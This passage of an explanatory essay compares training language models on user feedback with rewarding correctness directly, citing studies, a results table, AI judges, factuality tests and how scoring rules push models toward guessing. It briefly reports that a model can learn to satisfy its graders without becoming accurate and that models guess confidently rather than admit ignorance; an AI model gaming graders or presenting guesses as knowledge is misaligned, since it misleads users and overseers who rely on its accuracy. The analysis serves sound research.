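| Real conversations, Qwen3-8B model | MMLU-Pro | 62.5% | 63.3% |
| Real conversations, Qwen3-4B model | MMLU-Pro | 58.1% | 58.0% |
| Simulated users pointing out known errors | Average of four reasoning tests | 26.5% | 31.8% |
| AI comments in the style of users | Maths tests | 27.0% | 32.8% |

The rows use different models and tests, so the sizes of the gains aren't directly comparable. The simulated users in the third row never complained about a correct solution, because human experts had already marked the errors, but real users might. When Jin and colleagues trained on real conversations without filtering out poor examples, they lost most of the improvement in how well the model suited its users.

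Real users know things that a model doesn't, though. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked models to revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. On problems from real conversations, a larger model fixed 70% without feedback and 89% with it, and a smaller model fixed 26% without and 53% with. The researchers didn't train the models on these revisions. For real conversations, an answer counted as fixed roughly when it did what the user had asked, and a user can ask for something false.

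They avoided this last problem in a second test by inserting errors, such as a reversed cause and effect, into good answers. Feedback raised the share of these errors that the larger model fixed from 86% to 96%, and the share that the smaller model fixed from 43% to 78%. The larger model had inserted the errors and written the feedback, so the feedback was better informed than most users' would be. Together, the two tests are good evidence that feedback can improve accuracy when the user has noticed a real mistake. A programmer who has just run some broken code has noticed one, but a patient often won't notice a mistake in a plausible medical answer.

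Peng, Qi and colleagues' *WildReward* (2026) trained a reward model on 186,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. The model performed as well as or better than conventional reward models, and it improved with feedback from more users. Users' reactions are therefore useful for training in general. But Meta's reward model, which also predicted users' reactions well, couldn't reliably identify factual answers.

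### Rewarding correctness directly

In maths and programming, developers can often catch mistakes before users do, by automatically comparing an answer with a known solution or running the code. They commonly have the model attempt a problem many times, then train it on the attempts that pass. This gives the model no credit for a wrong answer that sounds friendly or confident.

Most medical or legal questions need a person's judgement. Developers can pay experts to grade answers, or have an AI judge apply experts' criteria, such as the physicians' lists in HealthBench. But AI judges can miss the improvement that matters. In tests by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, when only the revision written with a real user's feedback had fixed the problem, the AI judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

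Developers also use factuality tests such as SimpleQA. These tests cover only part of what people ask, since 19% of the prompts in Search Arena were requests to look up a fact. A model could do well on such tests and still give misleading advice about which treatment to choose.

Automatic checks and grading by physicians have the same purpose as Google's quality raters. Automatic checks are much more reliable than a rater who has a few minutes to judge a page, and physicians know more about medicine than raters do. But a developer has to choose which questions to check, as Google chooses which queries to sample, and a model can learn to satisfy its graders without becoming accurate on other questions. A low rating can lead Google to show a false page less often but doesn't change the page, whereas a low reward trains a model to write something else.

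The scoring rule affects whether a model should guess or answer "I don't know." If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a model with a 10% chance of being right should guess, because guessing earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess loses 0.8 points on average, and the model should guess only when its chance of being right is above 50%.

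In October and November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that leading models differ widely in how often they guess when they can't answer a question correctly. These results don't show whether users reward guessing, because the firm's test doesn't record users' reactions and the differences could come from many parts of training. A company could test this by giving some users an "I don't know" where others get a confident wrong guess, then comparing the two groups' ratings and return visits.
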